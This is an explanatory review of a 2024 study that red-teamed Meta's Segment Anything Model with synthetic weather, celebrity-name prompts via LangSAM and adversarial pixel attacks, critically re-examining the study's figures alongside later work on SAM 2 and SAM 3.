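# Red-Teaming the Segment Anything Model: the 2024 study by Przemysław Biecek's group

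## Segment Anything and the red-teaming programme of Biecek's group

*Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) is a workshop paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Its authors are Krzysztof Jankowski, Bartłomiej Sobieski, Mateusz Kwiatkowski, Jakub Szulc, Michał Janik, Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek, all from the University of Warsaw or the Warsaw University of Technology. They studied the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. SAM outlines objects in images. When a user clicks on a car, for example, it marks the car's pixels. Red-teaming, a term from security, means deliberately searching for a model's failures so that someone can understand and fix them.

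The group ran three tests. In the first, it compared the outlines SAM drew on photographs of city streets with those SAM drew after image-generating software had changed the same scenes to night or added snow, wet roads or drops on the windscreen. In the second, the group asked a text-driven tool built on SAM to find named celebrities in grids of nine faces. In the third, it altered the pixels of photographs of people, using changes computed to make SAM fail to outline the person.

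### From a click to a mask

SAM is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, took the idea from language models, which learn to predict the next word and can then perform many different tasks depending on the prompt. SAM's counterpart to next-word prediction is promptable segmentation. The prompt is a point, a box or a rough mask that indicates what to outline, and the output is a mask, the set of pixels that the model assigns to one object. The mask only has to be "valid", so if a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, a reasonable outline of either is enough.

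The model's image encoder, a large vision transformer, first turns the picture into an array of numerical features. This step is slow but runs only once per image. A prompt encoder turns the point or box into a few vectors that record its position and type. In the mask decoder, the image features and prompt vectors update each other through attention. The decoder then uses the result to build a small classifier that gives every location a probability of belonging to the object. The prompt encoder and mask decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a user can keep clicking on the same picture without waiting.

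A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. To handle such ambiguity, SAM can return three masks for one click, often a whole, a part and a subpart, each with an estimate of its quality. During training, only the best of the three counts towards the error. If the model had a single output, it would tend to average the shirt and the person into one mask that fits neither.

No dataset of the necessary size existed, so Meta used early versions of SAM to make one. Professional annotators first produced 4.3 million masks in 120,000 images, using SAM interactively. They then added 5.9 million masks of objects that the automatic masks had missed. In the last stage, Meta prompted the model with a regular grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million images and kept the high-confidence, stable masks. This produced 1.1 billion masks, 99.1% of them generated automatically. The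 annotators didn't name the objects they outlined, so SAM learned object boundaries but not object names. Meta also blurred faces and licence plates in the images it released.

The weather test and the pixel attacks both score masks by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two masks divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one mask has 100 pixels, another has 80, and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is only 60/120 = 0.5, even though three quarters of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one. Identical masks score 1 and disjoint masks score 0. Mintun and colleagues cite earlier estimates that human annotators agree at an IoU of 0.85 to 0.91.

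*Red-Teaming the Segment Anything Model* reports that, on photographs of people, SAM's mean IoU with the reference mask was about 0.55 after one randomly placed point and about 0.90 after three. A single point can leave it unclear which object to outline, so a low IoU can mean either that SAM outlined the intended object badly or that it outlined a different one well. IoU measures agreement between two masks, so it measures accuracy only where the reference mask is correct.

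### Text that stops at the detector

The released SAM does not accept text prompts. Mintun and colleagues tried them as a proof of concept, using a version with a modified training procedure. During training, they prompted this version with image features from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a common numerical space. At test time, they replaced the image features with CLIP's features for a phrase, such as "beaver tooth grille". They showed examples but reported no scores.

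Since the public code lacks this option, Jankowski and colleagues used LangSAM, an open-source tool that Medeiros (2023) published as *lang segment anything*. LangSAM combines SAM with GroundingDINO, a detector that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Grounding DINO*. The detector extracts features from an image and a text and fuses them. It then scores each image feature by its best match with any part of the text and keeps the top 900. It uses these to predict boxes, each paired with a phrase from the text. LangSAM passes the boxes to SAM, which outlines the object each box appears to contain.

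The text prompt never reaches SAM, so if someone types "wheel" and the detector draws its box around a headlamp, SAM will outline the headlamp, possibly very accurately.

Jankowski and colleagues describe GroundingDINO's role inconsistently. In describing the celebrity test, they call it a "text encoder" that stands in for CLIP, and they take the swap as evidence that SAM's prompt encoder is flexible. In describing the pixel attacks, they correctly say that SAM's only prompt is a box, and explain that they chose this design because SAM does not accept text. LangSAM replaces nothing inside SAM, whose prompt encoder receives a box just as it would if a person drew one with a mouse. The celebrity-name results therefore concern the detector and SAM together, while the attack results concern SAM alone because the group held the box fixed.

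Testing the combination is still reasonable, because Meta's researchers designed SAM to be combined with other models. They give the example of a cat detector whose bounding boxes serve as prompts for SAM, and they acknowledge that biases may arise when SAM is part of a larger system.

Meta has since released two successors. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to video by adding a memory of earlier frames, and kept clicks, boxes and masks as prompts. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) made the model itself accept text, in the form of short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus", and outline every matching object.

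### From explaining models to questioning them

Biecek came to red-teaming from statistics and explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to show the way a model arrives at its outputs. He is a professor at both Warsaw universities and leads a research group called MI2.AI. His home page, *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, prominently features DALEX, his open-source software for examining predictive models. Baran (2026) puts its downloads at over two million in *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska*, an award notice from the Foundation for Polish Science. Biecek also wrote a textbook with Tomasz Burzykowski, *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021). Its title echoes exploratory data analysis, in which statisticians look through a dataset with an open mind before settling on a question. Biecek wants people to examine finished models in the same way.

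What they should be looking for is the subject of a paper at ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference, which he wrote with Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, divide the field in two. BLUE XAI serves the people whom a model's decisions affect, such as a bank's customers or a hospital's patients. They need explanations simple enough to follow, and the concerns are trust, law and ethics. RED XAI serves developers and auditors, who can cope with complicated explanations as long as these are faithful to the model and help to find its bugs. The colours come from security, where a red team attacks a system to find its holes and a blue team defends it. (They also work as acronyms, RED for research, explore and debug. BLUE takes more effort.)

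Biecek and Samek complain that the field has neglected RED. They write that reviewers often demand user studies even for debugging tools that no lay user will ever see. As evidence, they go through about a dozen recent survey papers and find that most are concerned with trust and human values. That is thin support for a claim about a whole field, and they themselves note that companies may keep their best debugging methods secret, in which case published surveys would undercount RED work.

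Their argument about foundation models is stronger. Developers can test a conventional model on the one task it was built for, but people find new uses for a foundation model after its release, often ones that nobody had in mind during training, and each use can fail in its own ways. The need for exploration and debugging therefore grows with the number of possible applications. SAM fits this description closely, since Mintun and colleagues present it as a component for "tasks unknown at the time of model design". The argument directly supports more testing after release, but it would take specific cases to show that explanation methods are the right tool for that testing.

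The group had published another red-teaming study in March 2024, a month before the SAM study. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) examined EAGLEEYES, the winner of a competition to estimate soil properties from hyperspectral images, which record light in 150 or more narrow wavelength bands instead of the usual three colours. The model mattered beyond the competition because it had inspired the one intended for the Intuition-1 satellite.

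They used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. For a single prediction, SHAP credits each input feature with the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. These credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, so one can also total them for a whole wavelength band or a type of preprocessing.

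EAGLEEYES relied on less than 1% of its features. It put 90% of its predictions in a narrow range and made large errors on unusual soils. The researchers then trained a reduced version on 3 of the 1,200 features. Its mean error for phosphorus was 23.3, against 22.6 for the full model. Across all the soil properties and all four versions of the model, using fewer features worsened performance by at most about 5%.

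This discovery is useful for a satellite with little computing power, but it is less clear that it fixed anything. A model that matches the original's average error with three features may well have the same trouble with unusual soils, and average error is a poor measure of that. Still, the explanation method was useful, because the competition score alone would not have shown that nearly all of the input was unnecessary.

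### A scale for how hard a model has been tested

In August 2025, Biecek and Samek gave this kind of work a name and a structure in *Model Science*. They argue that data science centres on a dataset and fits many models to it, whereas work on large reusable models should centre on one model and probe it with many datasets, some of them synthetic. Their proposed discipline has four pillars: verification (checking whether the model works), explanation (finding out how it works), control (changing its behaviour) and interface (the tools through which people explore the model and learn how far to trust it).

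Under verification, *Model Science* sets out levels of model evaluation. The text refers to five levels, but the numbering starts at 0. Neither *Model Science* nor the 2024 study assigns the SAM tests to levels, so the last column of the table below assigns them using the 2025 definitions.

| Level | What the evaluation uses | Example | SAM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or an unintended new use with no check | A model moved to a task it was not designed for | |
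| 1 | The training data | Significance of coefficients in a linear model | |
| 2 | Separate data with a similar distribution | A random split into training and test sets | |
| 3 | Data that differ in time, place, device or the like | Credit scoring checked on a later period | Weather |
| 4 | A search for failures without access to the model's internals | Drivers who misstate their mileage to lower a premium | Black-box attacks |
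| 5 | The same search with full access to the model | Gradients computed on an openly available model | White-box attacks |

The white-box and black-box rows are straightforward, since white-box attacks use the model's weights and black-box attacks do not. The weather test fits level 3 slightly less well, because Biecek and Samek associate that level with "realistic" data and software generated the snow and raindrops.

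The celebrity test does not fit naturally into any row of the scale, because the scale grades how severely someone has checked that a model does its job, while the test checks for an ability the model should not have. A system could pass at every level and still recognise faces it should not.

Applying the scale to SAM also exposes an ambiguity in the scale. The definitions describe how an evaluator tests a model, but the accompanying summary describes a result, a model "working fine" on the data in question. SAM has reached level 5 according to the definitions, because somebody attacked it with full access, but not according to the summary, because those attacks destroyed its masks. The levels are therefore best read as a record of which tests someone has run. Doing well at a higher level also does not imply doing well at the lower ones. SAM largely withstood the two black-box methods at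 level 4 but lost many of its masks to drops on a windscreen at level 3.

### How well the SAM study fits the programme

The citations do not support reading this work as a single plan with the SAM study as its practical part. The reference list of *Model Science* includes neither the SAM study nor the hyperspectral one, although it includes several other papers by Baniecki, Sobieski and Zaigrajew. The SAM study cites nothing by Biecek. In *RedTeaming AI models for Trustworthy AI*, slides for a research-funding event in May 2024, Biecek (2024) listed the attacks on SAM as "Bonus 1", next to the group's other conference work.

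Jankowski and colleagues conclude that users of SAM should "rely on explainability analysis" to learn its strengths and weaknesses in a given task, but their own study contains almost no such analysis. The closest is a step in FIGA, the attack they devised, which ranks pixels by how strongly each affects the error and then changes only those at the top. Such a ranking, called a saliency map, is a basic explanation method. The researchers use it to choose which pixels to change, not to interpret what SAM relies on.

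Jankowski and colleagues also borrowed the layout of their grid of faces from XAI, where researchers use grids to check explanations. For example, they put three dogs and a cat into one picture and see whether the explanation for a classifier's "cat" output points to the quarter with the cat. Jankowski and colleagues state, however, that their own test has "no connection to other explanation techniques".

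In the hyperspectral study, the researchers used SHAP to get an idea of what was wrong, then confirmed it with a retrained model. In the SAM study, they observed failures from outside and, where they offered a cause, took it from earlier literature. For instance, they attributed the damage from raindrops to SAM's reliance on texture without examining its internals to check. MI2.AI uses the word "red-teaming" for both approaches. In the group's *Thesis proposals*, the topic listed under that heading is explaining image classifiers with the help of image generators. The SAM study shares RED XAI's audience and its purpose of finding faults so that developers can fix them, but it is red-teaming in the older security sense and leaves explanation for later.

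Biecek now directs the Centre for Credible AI at the Warsaw University of Technology, where the colours now appear in team names. According to the centre's *our team* page, the RED-XAI team works on "verification, exploration and control", analysing and testing foundation models that combine text, images and structured data. BLUE-XAI studies users' trust, and two other teams work on the life sciences and on physics. Baniecki, Sobieski and Zaigrajew are among the centre's researchers.

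In public Biecek has talked mostly about language models, but his concern is similar. Interviewed for Science in Poland's *AI ‘hacks our thinking system' to appear correct, warns expert* (2025), he said that good measures of success exist for tasks like finding tumours in X-rays, but not for a growing number of other problems. He gave the example of discrimination, which the law forbids, but nobody can certify a system as fair without a way to measure unfairness. He added that understanding of AI "has not kept pace with its development". In November 2026 the Foundation for Polish Science honoured him for promoting sound data analysis and debunking myths about AI. Baran reports that he also runs a public poll called Epic Fails, which uses well-known AI blunders to illustrate real dangers, such as invented facts and chatbots that flatter their users.

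## Do the masks survive bad weather?

Snow changes how a street looks without changing where the cars and buildings are. A segmentation model is robust to natural changes of this kind if it still draws the right outlines. Most early robustness tests of SAM instead used artificial filters, which a researcher can apply to any picture at a chosen strength. A model that handles every filter in a standard test might still draw the wrong outlines at dusk.

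In *Robustness of SAM*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran one of the broader filter tests, applying 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to 100 images from SAM's training data. At the greatest strength, masks from the largest version of SAM had a mean IoU of 0.68 to 0.88 with its masks of the clean images for 14 of the 15 corruptions. For zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a camera zooms during an exposure, the mean IoU was 0.37. They concluded that SAM would probably do well in the real world.

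Jankowski and colleagues object that most such distortions "will never happen in real life". They chose weather because it does happen, and because other researchers had begun to use SAM for intelligent vehicles. An earlier study had tested SAM on driving scenes in bad weather, but it used Photoshop to add the weather, and the Warsaw group thought the results looked little like real photographs.

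The weather in the Warsaw test is also artificial, though more lifelike. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) separates controlled perturbations, including computer-generated weather effects, from real driving scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow. By that division, the Warsaw test is controlled.

### Seven versions of the same street

The photographs come from Cityscapes, a collection of dashboard pictures of city streets. In 2021 Valentina Muşat and colleagues turned it into Multi-weather-city using generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Multi-weather-city contains seven altered versions of the streets, none with fog. Because the scene stays the same, a mask from the original photograph can serve as the reference for every version.

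Jankowski and colleagues first ran SAM in its automatic mode, with a grid of points as prompts. They kept the k largest masks, on the reasoning that these hold the most important objects (they do not give k), and computed the centre point of each. They then prompted SAM with the same points on the altered image and compared the new masks with the old. For an altered image x′, the score is

score(x′) = (1/k) Σᵢ IoU(Mᵢ, SAM(x′, cᵢ))

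where Mᵢ is the i-th mask from the original photograph and cᵢ is its centre. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these scores. Its last column multiplies the score for each condition by the score for drops alone.

| Street | Without drops | With drops | Product of separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | not reported | 0.76 ± 0.11 | |
| Wet | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.16 | 0.61 |
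| Snow | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Night | 0.70 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.53 |

These are the figures printed above the study's histograms. The running text swaps two of them, giving 0.80 for night and 0.70 for wet roads. The histogram figures are more likely to be right, since plotting code usually takes them straight from the data.

According to the abstract, adverse weather and raindrops significantly distort the masks. Drops alone did less damage than that suggests. SAM scored 0.76 with drops in ordinary light, better than it did with a dry windscreen at night. Combined conditions caused the worst losses. Jankowski and colleagues describe the distributions of scores as roughly normal. If so, about one in six night pictures with drops scored below 0.25.

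If darkness and drops each removed a fixed share of the overlap, independently of the other, together they would leave 0.70 × 0.76 = 0.53, but the actual score was 0.39. This suggests that darkness and drops make each other's effects worse, though multiplying the scores is only a rough test and not one the Warsaw group uses. With the night score from the paper's text instead of the histogram, the product rises to 0.61 and the gap widens. The result for wet roads is less clear, because their score with drops, 0.57, is slightly below the product of the histogram figures and slightly above the product of the text's figures.

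### Agreement with itself

The reference masks are SAM's own, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. SAM's score would fall if it mistook a shadow for an object in daylight but outlined the road correctly at night, and it would score 1 if it produced the same wrong mask both times.

SAM's daylight masks of such streets are not always good. Liu, Das and colleagues (*Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation*, 2026) tested a small version of SAM on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, prompting it with a box around each object and a point inside it. Its masks had a mean IoU of only 0.54 with the human annotators' masks.

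Jankowski and colleagues also report no control in which they prompt the unaltered photograph at the same centre points. This matters because a single point is ambiguous. Even with no change in the weather, a point on a car door may yield a mask of only the door where the automatic mode had kept the whole car.

Unless snow improved the agreement, the snow result means that the unaltered photographs would have scored at least 0.87, so the missing control could account for at most 0.13 of any loss. That leaves a loss of between 0.17 and 0.30 from darkness and between 0.11 and 0.24 from drops. The missing control would not explain the score of 0.39 for night pictures with drops. If the unaltered photographs scored 0.87, the expected score from multiplying the two effects would be 0.87 × (0.70/0.87) × (0.76/0.87) = 0.61, even further above 0.39.

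The centre of a mask can also lie outside the object. A road that curves around a parked van may have its centre on the van, and SAM would then outline the van instead of the road and score badly. The high snow score suggests this was uncommon, but a control would have shown whether it was.

Keeping the largest masks favours roads and buildings over pedestrians and distant cars. It also tends to raise the scores, because the same error lowers IoU more on a small object. If SAM trims two pixels from every side of a square 100 pixels wide, the IoU is 96²/100² = 0.92. For a square 20 pixels wide, it is 16²/20² = 0.64.

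The weather is synthetic, and a generator can smear or repaint an object, so the correct mask may change. Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge that style transfer can change the masks but consider the effect minor, without measuring it. Pictures of drops at night combine two effects, so the generators may cause some of the extra loss there.

### Texture, or something in the way

Jankowski and colleagues explain their results by arguing that snow, night and wet roads mainly change an image's colours, whereas drops change its texture. A 2023 study by Chaoning Zhang and colleagues had found that SAM relies on texture more than on shape. According to Qiao and colleagues, that study used synthetic images whose regions differed in texture.

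The weather scores only partly fit this explanation. Adding drops lowered the score in every condition, but one of the supposed colour changes (night or wet roads, depending on which figures are right) scored 0.70, which is worse than drops alone.

Other evidence is mixed. Qiao and colleagues repainted pictures of six kinds of object in five artistic styles, which changed the texture everywhere but kept the shapes. SAM's mean IoU ranged from 0.61 to 0.75, a real loss but a smaller one than expected if SAM depended strongly on texture. Unlike the Warsaw group, *TextureSAM* (2025) argues that vision transformers, the kind of network in SAM's image encoder, favour overall shape over local texture. *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the well-established texture bias is found in convolutional networks, an older design. It instead examines tree-like shapes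 and low contrast as possible sources of SAM's difficulties, and low contrast would fit the night result well.

The two views may be more compatible than they sound. SAM might place boundaries where texture changes, and repainting a whole picture leaves many of those changes in place, while raindrops would add false ones.

A simpler possibility is that the drops hide parts of the image. When Qiao and colleagues replaced random patches of an image with noise, the largest SAM scored 0.92 with a fifth of the image hidden, 0.61 with two fifths and 0.23 with four fifths. A drop may also land on the prompt point, in which case SAM may correctly outline the drop. The Warsaw group did not repeat the test with plain grey discs or with drops that avoid the prompt points, either of which would help to tell these explanations apart.

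### Real fog, rain and darkness

Jankowski and colleagues conclude that nobody should use SAM unmodified in critical applications such as self-driving cars. That is sensible advice, but their test is a weak basis for it. A lower IoU does not show that a car would miss a pedestrian, and a driving system can also use earlier frames and other sensors. In their closing section, they are milder and call SAM robust to changing weather unless conditions become extreme and water drops distort the image.

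Later measurements on real photographs are more informative. Several use ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness with annotated masks. Liu and colleagues tested three generations of the model on it, again with a box and a point for every object:

| Photographs | SAM | SAM 2.1 | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary conditions | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| ACDC, fog | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
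| ACDC, snow | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ACDC, rain | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ACDC, night | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The two collections contain different streets and objects, so the table cannot show that fog makes streets easier to outline, or how much the weather reduced accuracy. Within ACDC, night is the hardest condition for all three models, which is a small further reason to trust the Warsaw histograms over the text. The gap between fog and night shrinks from 0.18 for SAM to 0.08 for SAM 3. Model size may explain part of that improvement, since this SAM has about 90 million parameters and SAM 3 has 458 million.

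Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherReasonSeg*, also found night hardest. SAM 2, prompted with the correct boxes, scored 0.82 in fog and snow, 0.80 in rain and 0.75 at night. Their figures are probably higher because they discarded objects that were hard to make out. *PGE-SAM* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.92 for the original SAM on 554 real photographs of conspicuous objects in varied weather and light, but 0.78 on a separate set of low-light pictures.

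All of these tests show the model where to look, but nobody does that for a self-driving car. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, gave SAM 3 only the names of objects, such as cars and pedestrians, and scored the boxes it drew around them in their own driving footage. They used mean average precision, which falls when a model misses objects, detects ones that aren't there or places its boxes loosely. SAM 3 averaged 56% over 24 combinations of route and weather or lighting. It scored 54% on an unlit rural road but only 27% on an unlit highway, and they suggest this is because speed blurred images that already had little contrast. Some differences are surely due to chance, since each combination had just 30 images. On the campus route, for example, SAM 3 scored higher in fog (69%) than in good light (50%).

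Gohari and colleagues consider 56% too low for safety-critical driving and recommend adding lidar or radar. They also think SAM 3 is too slow to run in a car, so they used it to label footage in advance and trained a faster detector on those labels. This raised the detector's average from 34% to 50%. This approach depends on SAM's labels being good enough to train on.

### Training on bad weather

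As a remedy, Jankowski and colleagues suggest fine-tuning SAM on specially augmented photographs. They did not try it.

In *Enhancing Self-Driving Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Ravindran, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on for SAM on driving photographs with fog, rain and snow filters. On 177 heavily filtered pictures of cars, IoU was 43% higher with the add-on than with the original model. The test pictures had the same kind of filters as the training pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how the add-on would perform in real weather. The numbers also warrant some caution because, in a second experiment with SAM 2, the overall scores for two different datasets are identical to three decimal places.

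In one comparison in *GaRA-SAM* (2025), SAM scored 74.3, a version adapted on synthetic corruptions scored 80.0, and a version trained on real degraded photographs scored 89.7. Synthetic weather helped, but real photographs helped much more, although part of their advantage may come from a closer match between training and test images.

Liu and colleagues trained an add-on and the mask decoder of SAM 3 on everyday photographs with artificially altered lighting. The modified model's score rose by 0.08 to 0.10 in all four ACDC conditions, although it had not been trained on ACDC. This is the best support so far for the Warsaw group's suggestion, but SAM 3 gained about as much on clear photographs, 0.06 to 0.12, when it was trained and tested within the same collection. Similarly, retraining the original SAM's decoder on real night scenes raised its score on other night scenes from 0.48 to 0.79,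 while the same treatment on ordinary Cityscapes pictures raised it from 0.54 to 0.77. Most of the improvement at night may therefore have come from learning what the annotators count as an object, and a smaller part from adapting to the dark.

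## Does the system recognise celebrities by name?

The second Warsaw test checked whether LangSAM, the tool that passes GroundingDINO's boxes to SAM, could correctly identify people by name. Anyone could use a tool with this ability to find a particular person in crowd photographs without a face-recognition system or a reference photograph.

A system can beat chance at this task without recognising anyone. Angelina is usually a woman's name, so a tool that marks every woman when prompted with "Angelina Jolie" will find her more often than random guessing would. Guessing someone's sex from a first name is much less of a threat to privacy than recognising their face, and a useful test has to distinguish between the two.

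### Nine faces and a name

Jankowski and colleagues chose 16 people, eight women and eight men, from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They put photographs of nine different people into a 3×3 grid and prompted LangSAM with one full name. A cell counted as flagged if the detector drew a box there and SAM returned a mask. They used nine faces because, with only one, the tool could succeed by outlining the only person in the picture. They also rearranged the faces in each grid five times to check whether position mattered.

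Precision is the share of flagged faces that belong to the named person. Recall is the share of that person's appearances that the system flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table lists the results by precision. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the average number of faces flagged per grid when the named person appears exactly once. The two italicised rows are baselines that follow from the design of the grid. Jankowski and colleagues did not calculate them.

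| Name in the prompt | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Faces flagged per grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Burrell | 34.3 | 80.6 | 48.1 | 2.3 |
| Prince William | 32.5 | 68.0 | 43.9 | 2.1 |
| Nicolas Cage | 31.5 | 52.1 | 39.2 | 1.7 |
| Abdullah Gul | 25.7 | 50.0 | 33.9 | 1.9 |
| Keira Knightley | 25.0 | 43.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 |
| Jennifer Lopez | 24.9 | 53.6 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Britney Spears | 23.2 | 96.6 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
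| Angelina Jolie | 22.9 | 73.4 | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| *Flag everyone of the same sex* | *21.1* | *100* | *34.9* | *4.7* |
| Salma Hayek | 17.3 | 87.4 | 28.8 | 5.1 |
| Jennifer Aniston | 15.6 | 40.7 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
| Nicole Kidman | 12.7 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 5.2 |
| Mick Jagger | 11.9 | 73.1 | 20.4 | 6.1 |
| Madonna | 11.2 | 99.7 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Orlando Bloom | 11.1 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Michael Jackson | 11.1 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 9.0 |
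| *Flag everyone* | *11.1* | *100* | *20.0* | *9.0* |
| Keanu Reeves | 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

For Bloom and Jackson, LangSAM flagged essentially every face in every grid. Precision for both names was one in nine, which implies that the named person was always in the grid, so the test never checked whether the system could correctly return no match.

### Chance, and a guess at the person's sex

Jankowski and colleagues compare LangSAM with a classifier that flags each face at random with probability q, and by that standard LangSAM does better than chance on most of the names. One face in nine is the right one, so the random classifier's precision is 1/9, or 11.1%, whatever q is. Its recall is q, and its F1 is 2q/(1 + 9q), which reaches its maximum of 20% when it flags every face.

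Suppose the system can tell men from women and infer the named person's sex from the name, but has no other information about them. The other eight faces come from 15 people, seven of whom have the same sex as the named person. A grid therefore contains on average 1 + 8 × 7/15 = 4.73 people of that sex. Flagging all of them gives a precision of 1/4.73 = 21.1% and an F1 of 2/(1 + 4.73) = 34.9%. If the system flags only some of them, chosen at random, recall and F1 fall but precision stays at 21.1%. Precision is therefore better for comparing names for which the system flagged very different numbers of faces.

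Eight of the 16 names score above 21.1%: Burrell, Prince William and Cage by a wide margin, and the other five by 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points. The study's standard deviations for these five names are 0.5 to 2.6 points, but they reflect only the rearrangement of faces within a grid. Using different photographs could easily change the scores by more. Average precision across all 16 names is 19.7%, which is above chance but slightly below the same-sex baseline.

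The system found Britney Spears 97% of the time, but this is less impressive than it looks because it flagged 4.2 faces per grid, and choosing that many women at random would have found her 88% of the time. It did clearly better than random choice for Paul Burrell, a former royal butler, finding him 81% of the time compared with an expected 50%.

Besides sex, a system could go by age, ethnicity, clothing and the style of the photograph, all of which may match associations with a name. If a description fits the named person and n of the other 15, flagging everyone who fits it gives a precision of 1/(1 + 8n/15). That is 38.5% for n = 3 and 31.9% for n = 4, so a description that also fitted three or four of the other men would give about the same score as Burrell's. "Prince" suggests formal dress, and "Abdullah" suggests a region of the world. "Paul Burrell" suggests little beyond an English-speaking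 man, so his score is the best evidence in the table for actual recognition.

Jankowski and colleagues find it intriguing that both Burrell and Prince William have links to the British royal family. The system may associate both names with the same look, in which case it would often flag each man when prompted with the other's name. The paper does not report which wrong faces the system flagged, although that would be a simple way to check. Another way would be to fill each grid with people of the same sex and similar age, so that the system could not use sex or age to pick out a face.

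LangSAM found Keanu Reeves in only 9% of the grids, while flagging an average of 2.2 faces per grid at random would have found him in about 24%. Something about the name made LangSAM flag other people more often. If it treated "Keanu" as a woman's name, for example, it would mostly have flagged women.

### The detector does the matching

SAM never receives the celebrity's name. It could affect the score only by failing to return a mask for one of the detector's boxes, which would remove a flagged face but never add one. Yet in their introduction, Jankowski and colleagues credit SAM itself with the ability to "outperform a random classifier in facial classification tasks". The test also measured only which faces the system flagged, but in their conclusion they attribute details about celebrities to "embeddings created by LangSAM", the internal numerical representations.

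Jankowski and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that the biases could come largely from GroundingDINO, but reply that they are evaluating an end-to-end system. They add that the text component is easy to exchange, so developers should examine it before deploying such a system. The end-to-end argument is a good reason to test LangSAM, since a person whom the tool finds in a crowd is affected the same way whichever component was responsible. But someone who wants to fix the problem needs to know which component caused it, because retraining SAM would not change the detector's boxes. And if the text component is easy to exchange, the result for one detector is weak evidence about a system that uses another.

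### Names and faces in CLIP

Meta described but did not release a text-prompted version of SAM that used CLIP, and there is much stronger evidence that CLIP models recognise people. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) designed a test for whether a model's training data included pictures of a particular person. They give the model up to 30 photographs of the person and 1,000 possible names, each inserted into a phrase such as "a photo of [name]". For each photograph, the model picks the name whose text representation is closest to the photograph's. They repeat this with 21 phrasings and conclude that the person was in the training data if, for at least one phrasing, the model picks the correct name for most of the photographs.

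With 1,000 possible names, guessing the person's sex helps very little. If half the names match that sex, the chance of picking the right one for a single photograph rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and the system must also choose that name for more photographs than any other.

On three CLIP models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, the test identified more than 69% of the people who were in the data, even though each appeared fewer than 300 times. It produced no false positives, but only eight people in this experiment were absent from the data.

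Their second experiment has a better control. They added 100 celebrities to a smaller set of 2.8 million pairs, left out 100 others, and trained models on the result. When each added person appeared 75 times, the test identified over 95% of them and wrongly identified fewer than 2% of those left out. Since the researchers decided who was in the data, the difference must come from training and not from how well a name suits a face. The Warsaw test has no comparable group of people who were absent from the detector's training data.

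These results show that a model can learn to connect names with faces from ordinary web captions, but not that GroundingDINO did, because it is a different model trained on different data.

### SAM 3 and personal names

SAM 3 accepts text directly, so it no longer needs a separate detector to handle the name before it draws the outline. Carion and colleagues built its vocabulary with the help of a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The category "humans" has 11.0 million entries, nearly half the total. Most of these are probably individual people, because there cannot be that many kinds of human. The researchers used the catalogue to look for training images and to generate phrases that do not apply to a picture. A person's entry in the catalogue does not mean that SAM 3 learned their face. Names could also have entered the training data through web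 captions, from which the researchers extracted some of the phrases.

SAM 3's developers describe safety training that deals with slurs and judgements, such as "a smart person", rather than names. They gave the model these phrases as examples that match nothing, so that it would learn not to mark anyone in response. The model card warns against using SAM 3 for subjective judgements about people and leaves users to evaluate safety for their own purposes. None of the seven parts of the developers' main benchmark is devoted to people's names.

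SAM 3 should at least be less likely to flag everyone, as LangSAM did for Orlando Bloom. It scores each candidate object by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(object matches the phrase, given that the phrase applies to the image) × P(phrase applies to the image)

The second probability is the same for every object in the picture, so if the model cannot match a name to anything in it, a low value suppresses all the masks at once. Carion and colleagues measured how well models judge whether a phrase applies to a picture, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. SAM 3 scored 0.82, human annotators 0.94 and a small version of GroundingDINO 0.15. A detector this weak at rejecting phrases will often draw boxes for names it cannot recognise, which may explain many of LangSAM's false positives.

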